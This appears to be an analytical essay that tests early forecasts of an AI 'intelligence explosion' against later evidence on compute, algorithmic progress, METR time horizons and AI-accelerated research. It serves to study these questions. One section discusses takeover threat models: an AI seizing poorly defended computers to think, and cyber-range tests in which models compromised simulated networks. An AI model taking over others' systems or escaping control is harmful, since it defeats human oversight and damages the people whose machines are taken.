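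| k far above 1: "intelligence explosion" | Human ancestors became much cleverer without needing ever longer periods of evolution, and people have never been able to reinvest their gains in their own brains | The first AI with lasting returns improves vastly in a short time |

In the fizzle scenario, an AI that invests w units of work gets back only log(w). If w is 1,000, the return is 6.908, using natural logarithms. Reinvesting that raises the return to 6.915, and another round leaves the first three decimal places unchanged. The AI stalls even though it has used one self-improvement to make another.

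Yudkowsky attributed roughly the second view to Hanson, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed this. Growth under this view would still be fast by ordinary standards. Yudkowsky cited an earlier paper in which Hanson predicted that the world economy would double at a rate between once a month and once a year. At the monthly rate, it would grow a thousandfold in ten months. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether the growth would happen inside one AI or across the whole economy.

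The reactor also shows why the return alone does not determine the speed. Fermi's first reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output took two minutes to double because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. With the same k but no reliance on the delayed neutrons, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky specified that an explosion needs returns that are quick as well as large. He thought an AI could get quick returns by rewriting its software or acquiring existing computers instead of waiting for new chip factories. That is a good reason to expect shorter cycles than in the chip industry, but it doesn't establish that they would be short enough for a takeoff of weeks.

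His evidence from evolution has a similar limit. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so returns apparently did not collapse on the way to the human brain. But each step took a million years or more.

Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario for an intelligence explosion ends much as his 2001 scenario did, with nanotechnology obtained through commercial laboratories, some of which by then advertised 72-hour turnaround. But he claimed to know less in 2013. He called the size of the returns on cognitive reinvestment an open problem and wanted people on each side to write down models that historical data could refute. He listed the date of an intelligence explosion among the things people would like to know but probably can't.

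### Goertzel's revisions

Goertzel disagreed with the Singularity Institute more about danger than about speed. In an October 2010 blog post, he argued against what he called its "Scary Idea", that building an advanced AI without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. He accepted that human-level AI had a good chance of leading to vastly superhuman AI through an intelligence explosion, and he found it almost obvious that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value. But he did not think the Institute had made a clear case that this was the likely result.

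Some readers were puzzled that he could accept so much and still want to go ahead. He hoped to learn how to make AI safe by experimenting with early, childlike systems, which is sensible if they stay childlike for long enough. They probably would if takeoff lasted several years, as he expected, but might not in the faster takeoff Yudkowsky expected.

Goertzel (2011), in *The Hard Takeoff Hypothesis*, wrote that plots of technological progress suggested a singularity around 2040 to 2060 if current trends continued. This is much later than the ten years he gave in his 2006 talk, which assumed that people really tried. The two dates are compatible if he thought a serious effort could save several decades. Yudkowsky in 1999 similarly had one date for the world without him and an earlier one for his plan. Goertzel also used "singularity" in a different sense in 2011, to mean a time when technology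 in general changes too fast for an individual to follow.

By then the Institute itself was writing much more cautiously about dates, though it still expected a fairly rapid takeoff. Ten years earlier, its website had suggested 2008 or 2010. In an abstract for the same book, Anna Salamon of the Institute and Nick Bostrom wrote that roughly human-level AI may arrive "in this century" and that an intelligence explosion may follow shortly afterwards.

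### Do the early errors count against the later claims?

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel argued that people should not trust Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI for a long time. He counted the predictions about nanotechnology and the Institute's seed AI as clear failures. He considered the case for a fast takeoff unresolved but badly overconfident.

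His 2005 to 2020 range was wrong, which is good evidence of overconfidence on its own. His failed nanotechnology forecast adds less evidence than it seems to, because he made both forecasts at around the same age and one may have influenced the other.

Critics replied that he had been very young. One compared the nanotechnology prediction to a bad high school essay. Garfinkel answered that students who write bad essays don't usually found an organization and spend years acting on them. Another critic replied that it is better to act on an unusual belief than to hold it and do nothing. That may be true as a judgment of character, but it has little bearing on whether the forecasts are good.

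The critics also pointed out that Yudkowsky had explicitly disavowed his early opinions. This is a good reply to anyone who quotes them as his current views, but a weaker defence of his judgment, because neither the disavowal nor, on Garfinkel's reading, the 2008 posts explain why the forecasts went wrong.

The choice of examples was a more serious problem. Garfinkel had called them "cherry-picked" from the start. He later explained that he had formed a bad impression while reading old documents and used the cases that came to mind first. He conceded that his main conclusion didn't have enough support, but he still believed that Yudkowsky tended to make dramatic and overconfident predictions. One critic noted that the two clearest failures came from the beginning of Yudkowsky's career, so they didn't show a pattern across all of it. Garfinkel also dated the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement",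 a description of the takeoff scenario, to the 2008 debate, but it comes from a live debate with Hanson in 2011.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to the whole method. He thought most people with cleaner records had never made a large claim, and that anyone with original ideas will get a lot wrong. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted people to correct for this and still take his ideas very seriously. Garfinkel replied that having original ideas and giving reliable probabilities are different skills. Ngo's advice is enough for choosing what to read, but deciding how to divide money between AI and pandemics also requires reliable probabilities.

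Garfinkel later narrowed his claim about takeoff. He thought it had been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to be very confident of a fast takeoff, because the arguments had large gaps, but he did not claim that researchers had since agreed that takeoff would be slow. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied that the enormous power of general intelligence and the many flaws in human thinking were enough to make a hard takeoff very probable. These are good reasons to expect AI to go well beyond the human level, but they don't establish how quickly it would do so.

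In 1998 Yudkowsky told Hanson that he had based his estimate on how he thought his own design would work. By 2008 he had abandoned that design, but he still expected the takeoff to last weeks or hours.

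## Did a small team with modest hardware turn out to be enough?

Large companies built the leading AI systems of 2026, not a small team with modest hardware, and they mostly did so without designing the systems' thinking by hand. Their engineers write a program that defines a neural network and a rule for adjusting it, then train the network on an enormous amount of text until it predicts that text well. Further training makes it useful for conversation, programming or mathematics. Yudkowsky's team would have written the AI's first concepts and planned its first thought step by step, whereas a modern network acquires its concepts during training, and its makers only partly understand how it stores them.

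### Operations, dollars and people

The most concrete hardware figure from 2001 is Yudkowsky's example of 32 processors running at 2 GHz, which he said he had made up. If each processor completes one operation per cycle, the cluster would perform 6.4 × 10^10 operations a second, or about 2 × 10^18 a year.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, cites an estimate that OpenAI used 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, probably mostly in 2022. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that a human brain performs roughly 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime.

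Some language models need much less computation to train. The original 2017 version of the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, took about 2.3 × 10^19 operations. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) discusses nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it takes three hours on eight Nvidia H100 data-center chips, or about 4 × 10^19 operations if the chips run at half their peak speed.

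| Computation | Operations | Time on the 32 processors |
|---|---|---|
| Original Transformer, 2017 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 11 years |
| nanochat, about GPT-2's level | 4 × 10^19 | 20 years |
| One human lifetime | 3 × 10^23 | 150,000 years |
| GPT-4, 2022 | 2 × 10^25 | 10 million years |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 250 million years |

The processors of 2001 could sometimes do several operations per cycle, but a factor of about four makes little difference here. More importantly, Yudkowsky expected good design to replace most of the computing, and he never meant the cluster to train a network on text. He thought that even without good design, blind evolution might produce an AI on a machine performing 10^25 operations a second. That machine could have trained GPT-4 in two seconds. The method that worked therefore took far less computing than his brute-force route, but far more than the route he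 planned to take.

*The Plan to Singularity* asked for roughly $100,000 a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, about a thousand times that annual budget, and Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 cost about $490 million. Byrnes adds that companies now spend billions of dollars a year on training data written by human experts. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 credits more than 200 people, while the Singularity Institute's development team had two confirmed members in 2004.

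GPT-2's final training run was cheap because many other people had already done expensive work. Karpathy estimates that it cost OpenAI about $43,000, using 32 of Google's AI chips for a week, and nanochat reaches the same level for $73. The Institute could have afforded either, but the chips, the software tools, the Transformer and the huge supply of text on the web did not exist in 2001.

### Byrnes's case for a basement

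Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects somebody to reach superintelligence with a method that is closer to the way the brain learns and needs far less computing and work than language models. He doesn't expect language models ever to reach it. He estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards the cortex as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random. The genome is small, so the brain's basic design must be fairly simple, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets without any further change to this design. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish)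 core" that nobody has found yet.

He guesses that training a human-level AI of this kind would take less than a thousandth of the computing that language models used in 2022, which is less than 2 × 10^22 operations using the GPT-4 figure. One gaming graphics card might be enough, though he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s. At full speed, these would finish in about three weeks, close to his own estimate of a couple of weeks. The 32 processors in Yudkowsky's example would have needed ten thousand years, so even this defence of modest hardware depends on vastly faster computers.

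Byrnes also thinks that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, which ten people could do in three years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that assumes millions of person-years. Language models become useful quickly by imitating human text, but he thinks imitation stops helping near the limits of what people already know. A system that works things out for itself has to do the hardest part before it is useful at all. After that, he expects more training to take it well past people, as happened with the game-playing program AlphaZero. He estimates that it would go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in two years or less, possibly in a single training run.

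Byrnes's scenario differs somewhat from the 2001 plan. His programmers would write a learning algorithm and let it form its own concepts. His fast takeoff also doesn't need recursive self-improvement, because he thinks an AI that can do excellent AI research will already be past the critical point. And the 30 person-years begin only after many neuroscientists and AI researchers have spent decades on the problem, so a small team might finish the work without having done most of it.

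He admitted that very profitable breakthroughs rarely lie undiscovered for years. To show that it can happen, he pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that nobody had solved despite a million-dollar prize. The example shows that a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick answer, but companies hadn't spent billions of dollars on the problem the way they had on AI. Byrnes replied that even billions might not have been enough.

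### Would the first version be small?

In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that people would first build a worse version of the new method. It would waste a lot of computing power, so it would first work on a very large cluster, and companies would probably combine it with language models. He expects someone to automate big parts of AI research this way more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also doubts that a simple core means quick progress. A thirty-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, he wrote, but reaching their present level took many years of research.

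Greenblatt used the game of Go to estimate how much more computing an AI would need to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one, and he thinks AlphaZero would have needed 30 to 300 times as much. How long it takes to get that much more depends on how much a project already uses. A project on ten H100s could rent 3,000 of them the same week, while one that already fills the world's largest data center has to wait for someone to build a bigger one. Byrnes's scenario therefore depends heavily on the first version needing little computing. His argument from the brain doesn't establish this, because the brain shows only that an efficient method exists, and people may well find an inefficient one first.

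Greenblatt put the chance of the basement scenario at about 3%. He defined it as a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s going from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. Even that limit is about half a million times the speed of Yudkowsky's 32 processors. He didn't think events had already refuted the idea, but he treated the massive investment in AI as evidence of about two to one for gradual progress. People who expected gradual progress had predicted that investment, while the basement view implied almost nothing about it. Someone who had started with equal odds on the two views would now give the basement view one chance in three.

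Another commenter argued that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful. If the brain relies on, say, twenty innovations, an AI with only some of them should already do something worthwhile, and finding the rest could take a lot of work. Byrnes replied that an AI with some of the parts might still do nothing that language models can't, so nobody would notice it until it was nearly finished. A third person pointed out that engineers who copy a steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until they add the last piece. This answers the argument from evolution well, because researchers needn't find the parts in the order evolution did.

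Some critics doubt that the brain has a much better algorithm. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, argues that a teenager can learn to drive in about thirty hours, with vastly less data than a self-driving car needs, because the teenager has already had nearly two decades of training in how the world works. Byrnes agreed that the comparison was unfair, but said his own point was that nobody has yet built general intelligence as he uses the term.

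### What efficiency research supports

Better methods can make up for smaller computers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance, through better algorithms or better data. An earlier study estimated that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If a few clever people could produce gains like that on their own machines, the small-team view would look much more plausible.

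In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where the gains came from. They removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most improvements were worth less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total, but the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold. Even allowing for innovations they had not tested, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scales.

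They attributed most of the rest to two changes whose value grows with the size of the computer. One was the move from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the Transformer. In their experiments the Transformer's advantage rose from about 8 times to 29 times as the models improved, and they extrapolated it to 77 times at the scale of 2017's large models. The other was a better balance between network size and the amount of data. By their extrapolation to 2023, the two changes account for 88% of the gain they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale. They concluded that algorithmic progress had helped developers with large computers more than those with small ones.

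The Transformer can support either answer. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper, and they trained their main model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors. So a small group with modest hardware did make the most valuable single improvement of the period. But most of the group worked at Google, and most of the improvement's value appeared only when companies spent far more on computing. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that computing budgets for notable models have grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, a team whose hardware stays the same falls behind by a factor of more than a thousand in five years.

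Byrnes used the same research to argue for a sudden takeoff. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, he estimates that, apart from the Transformer and its proper tuning, better learning algorithms have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018. He guesses that nanochat's 600-fold saving over GPT-2 combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the program to the hardware, and 8 from better data. He infers that once people have a method, they soon get close to the best it can do. If the same is true of a brain-like method, there would be no long series of inefficient versions to give warning.

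He calls this weak evidence and says he is not an expert on training language models. The evidence counts against Greenblatt's expectation that the new method would take years to become efficient. But the Transformer's early history also suggests that a new method may show its full advantage only on large machines, which is closer to Greenblatt's view. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise finds that such gains can be part of an argument for or against a software-driven intelligence explosion.

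The most favourable figures for small teams come from MIRI, the Singularity Institute's successor. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the computing needed to match an existing capability falls. One way of averaging the data gives a 60-fold fall per year, and another gives 16-fold. The post forecasts a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold. GPT-4 took about 500,000 times as much computing to train as nanochat. If the computing needed fell 20-fold every year, a training run the size of nanochat's could match GPT-4 after 4.4 years, or after 19 years if it fell 2-fold.

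These savings let a small team catch up with a capability that someone else has already reached, partly by learning from the leaders. For example, Byrnes notes that developers often train small models on the output of much larger ones. The Institute planned to be first, so it would have had no leader to learn from.

Some people are still looking for a shortcut. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training extremely large networks on small, carefully filtered datasets, in the hope that they will learn from far fewer examples, as people do. If a proposal like this from one person worked on a cheap machine, it would be much better evidence for Byrnes's view than the history of language models is.

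### Was it a good plan anyway?

A plan can be worth trying even if it probably won't work. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had argued with Yudkowsky about this since 2004, returned to the subject in late 2025 in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Dai, 2025). He considers the version of the plan that the Institute, by then called MIRI, held around 2013, which was to build a Friendly AI powerful enough to change the world. He expects a defender to say that nobody knew how hard it would be to give an AI the right goals, so the plan was worth trying in case that proved easy.

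Dai rejects this defence. He thinks the plan was a mistake even given what people knew at the time, because a small team can easily miss safety problems that it doesn't know how to recognise. After solving the problem it had identified, the team would then be confident enough to go ahead.

In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a colleague of Yudkowsky's said that MIRI had to start making technical progress because no one else would. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the final project might not take place at MIRI. Someone who had spent years around MIRI's researchers replied to Dai that, as far as they had seen, the central plan was to make technical progress, build a wider research field and help important decision-makers think more clearly. Another person replied that any group that builds such an AI will overlook some problems and gain alarming power, and that today's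 builders will probably do worse than the MIRI of 2010 would have.

The last reply may be right about today's companies, but it only compares one builder with another, so it is a weaker defence of racing to build the AI if slowing everyone down was a realistic alternative. Dai's criticism applies even more strongly to the plan of 2000, when Yudkowsky still assumed that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out what was right. The team never got far enough for its blind spots to matter.

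### Breaking into other computers

The singularitarians also expected an AI to take over poorly defended computers on the Internet and use them to think. This would work only if the AI could break in and the captured machines made it more capable.

There is now good evidence for the first part. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over without help. According to the institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one simulated company network in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. In December the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest network in every run they completed. The institute had hardened this network and left no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, so using a model for this is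 cheap, although training one is expensive.

The conditions favoured the models. The institute had turned off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. AISI had already cautioned that its ranges lack the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected real network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, a security company that tests models on real software and hardware, reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, against 17% for its predecessor, but none in the top category. That an AI could break into many of the world's computers was speculative in 2001 and is fairly plausible now, though tests on a simulated network can't show how far it would get before people responded.

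The institute measured whether the models could take control of a network. The captured machines did none of the models' own computation, so none of this shows an AI becoming more intelligent by taking over more computers.

Today's large models would run poorly on ordinary computers. DeepSeek-V3, which its Chinese developer published for anyone to run, has 671 billion adjustable numbers. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 42 PCs with 16 gigabytes apiece. To produce each word or piece of a word, the computation would have to pass through all 42 PCs in turn. If every handover took a tenth of a second, each piece would take about four seconds, while a data center produces dozens of pieces a second.

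An AI that captured a data center would avoid the delays and could run many copies of itself. The copies could do more work, but would become a more intelligent system only if that work included successful AI research. If Byrnes is right that a human-level AI could fit on one gaming graphics card, ordinary PCs would be much more useful to it, and this part of the 2001 scenario would be far more realistic than it is for today's models.

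## How fast has AI improved since it began to help with AI research?

AI has improved faster since it began to help with AI research, but over months and years, not weeks. On the best-known measure, the software tasks that public models can complete get about ten times longer each year. At Anthropic, one of the leading companies, models now improve about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of help from AI. Yudkowsky's estimate of a couple of weeks applied to an AI that had reached human level and could improve without its programmers. People still direct the research at the leading companies, so this record isn't yet a direct test of his estimate.

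### METR's time horizon

The 50% time horizon is a measure from METR, a California nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person needs.

METR pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts each task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR next fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

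P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls. If b is 1, the model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the model usually finishes several times faster. Its chance of success varies widely among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

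*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports results on new and harder tasks. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. METR estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year.

If this trend continued, the horizon would rise from 27 hours to 27,000 hours in ten doublings, or three years. A 27,000-hour task is more than thirteen years of full-time work. To fit ten doublings into Yudkowsky's two weeks, the horizon would have to double nearly 80 times as fast. The comparison is rough, because a model with a horizon a thousand times longer isn't a thousand times as intelligent in any clear sense.

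The trend has sped up. The first three rows below come from Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and the last comes from METR's November update.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| As of November 2026 | About 110 days | 10-fold |

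Part of this may come from changes in the tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) published estimates from a revised set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The older estimate's margin of error was wide enough to include the new one.

Even a modest continuing acceleration would make a large difference. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the next ten would take 21 months instead of 36, and the last would take just over five weeks. That is still slower than a hard takeoff, but it shows that a steady trend on a graph is of little use for predicting the end of the process.

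Forecasters have found it hard to judge the trend from a few months of data. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The leading model then had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about twelve. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. METR's figure for November was 27 hours, close to her original guess. The new tasks make this an imperfect test, but it is a reason not to read too much into one jump.

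### What the measure leaves out

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Most real work is messier, since an engineer, for example, has to remember earlier decisions, deal with colleagues and work out what the task is. METR therefore compares a model on a two-hour task with a new employee or freelancer, rather than with someone who knows the project well. It also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

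The November update included some tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of developers' recent progress has come from rewarding models for answers that a program can check, such as a correct proof or working code. It is much harder to train models this way to choose a research direction, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good.

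The exact number of hours is also uncertain. The twelve-hour estimate in early 2026 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tasks had become too easy to separate the best models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), LessWrong user ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time too, but the public data aren't enough to check this.

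Equal steps on the graph may not be equally difficult, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found across 228 tasks and 26 models that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. A model could therefore get from three minutes to thirty with much less improvement than it needed to get from thirty minutes to five hours. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but not the growth since March 2025, when the best models were already past thirty minutes.

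The most direct challenge comes from measurements inside the companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam compared OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own research with horizons extrapolated from METR's data. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about twelve and nine minutes.

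Some of this gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam matched them as closely as he could, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, and a handful of impossible tasks lowers an 80% horizon a great deal. If more than a fifth of short tasks are impossible, no model can have an 80% horizon. But a 33-fold gap is still about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's rate. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, METR's tasks are a poor guide to when AI can do a researcher's job.

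### How much AI research does AI do?

AI companies describe which parts of their research their models have taken over, but none has published a figure for the share that AI does. Such a figure would be hard to define.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a model. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would also work under human supervision.

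OpenAI's follow-up report in November found that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They did well at monitoring training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the part of the system that runs finished models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents in a day. The 46% suggests a 50% horizon of very roughly two or three hours on OpenAI's own work, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

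There is more evidence about speed at Anthropic, though outsiders can see little of it. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

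The team was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, but readers can't check its reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

A doubling of the overall pace requires a much larger speedup of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked through the steps:

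1. Progress comes from both better software and more computing power for training. If the growth in computing power stays the same, software has to improve about two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Better software needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of software progress is proportional to the square root of the labour. The researchers must therefore do between 2² and 3², or four to nine, times as much work.
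3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure has to be higher still. Cotra guesses about ten.

Cotra compares the speedup she estimates to a researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times, which fits her estimate well but doesn't strongly confirm it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey that Anthropic had used as evidence that its models were not close to automating research. It thought the survey showed little either way, because the sample was small, the answers were too coarse, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. The same problems apply when the answers point to a large speedup.

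### Experiments, computing power and checking

A tenfold speedup of researchers that only doubles overall progress also shows how much the rest of the process limits them. The companies need computers to test ideas, and AI that proposes ideas faster doesn't give them more computers. In Cotra's model, quadrupling labour only doubles the speed of software progress if the computing power for experiments stays the same.

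Her model still allows unlimited speed if labour becomes abundant enough, but a stricter model sets a limit. In a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR about Anthropic's speedup, a commenter considered researchers who spend half their time on coding and half on other work. If they need the two in fixed proportions, instant coding can at most double their output. Another commenter described something similar in product development, where a team could now test more ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

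Checking results is a similar bottleneck. An agent can run a hundred experiments overnight, but somebody has to notice if one had a bug or if a small gain will disappear on a larger model. AI can do some of this checking, but METR's results on judgment suggest it is still much worse at deciding what is worth testing.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. Some careful observers had expected less acceleration than METR found. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

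### What a six-week delay does

The same bottlenecks affect what happens when a company slows down on purpose. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January or later, to address safety and security concerns. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training.

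Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop its successors. He committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimated how much such waits would delay two milestones. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay to superintelligence with the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model.

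| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one waiting. All these figures come from a model of the future and have wide margins of error, but they show how much the forecasters' picture differs from the one in 2001. In a two-week takeoff, a company that obeyed a 60-day rule would have to stop completely, because the first improved version would still be waiting when the takeoff was due to end.

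### Christiano's prediction and Yudkowsky's reply

Long before these measurements, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a way to tell a gradual takeoff from a fast one. In his February 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he predicted a "slow" takeoff, in which world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even this slow takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history, and he expected it to feel extremely fast to the people living through it.

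His main argument was that before anybody builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one. The worse version will be very valuable, so companies will compete to build and use it, and the world will have changed a lot by the time the better version arrives. Large, sudden gains are rare in a field where many people are looking for them.

He also answered Yudkowsky's comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Evolution was not selecting for the ability to build a civilization, he argued, so this ability could appear rapidly once it became useful. But AI developers look for useful abilities at every step, so they are unlikely to miss such a large improvement.

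In written conversations with Christiano, released by MIRI in late 2021, Yudkowsky replied that he did not expect the economy to give much warning. He argued that regulation and slow institutions keep new technology out of large sectors such as housing and medicine, so an AI might become able to transform the world before anyone let it transform those sectors. He also doubted that a smooth trend in one quantity, such as how well a model predicts text, meant a smooth trend in what the model can do. He thought an AI could cross an important threshold with no visible break in the curve researchers were plotting.

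These positions are hard to compare because both men expected rapid change at the end and could accept a quiet period before it. They looked for a near-term disagreement and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary school students. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold medal standard by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached it by solving five of the six problems.

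If both had meant these probabilities exactly, the result would favour Yudkowsky's way of thinking by two to one. This is modest evidence, since someone can underestimate progress in mathematics and still be right about takeoff. Christiano had also given an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and neither model solved it.

### What the record favours

AI has been in wide public use since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. These four years fit well with Christiano's view, since he expected useful AI to spread well before superintelligence. The scenarios of 2001, in which a small team might work unnoticed until the last few weeks, fit poorly. Yudkowsky's 2021 position didn't rule out a period of wide public use, but it gave no particular reason to expect one.

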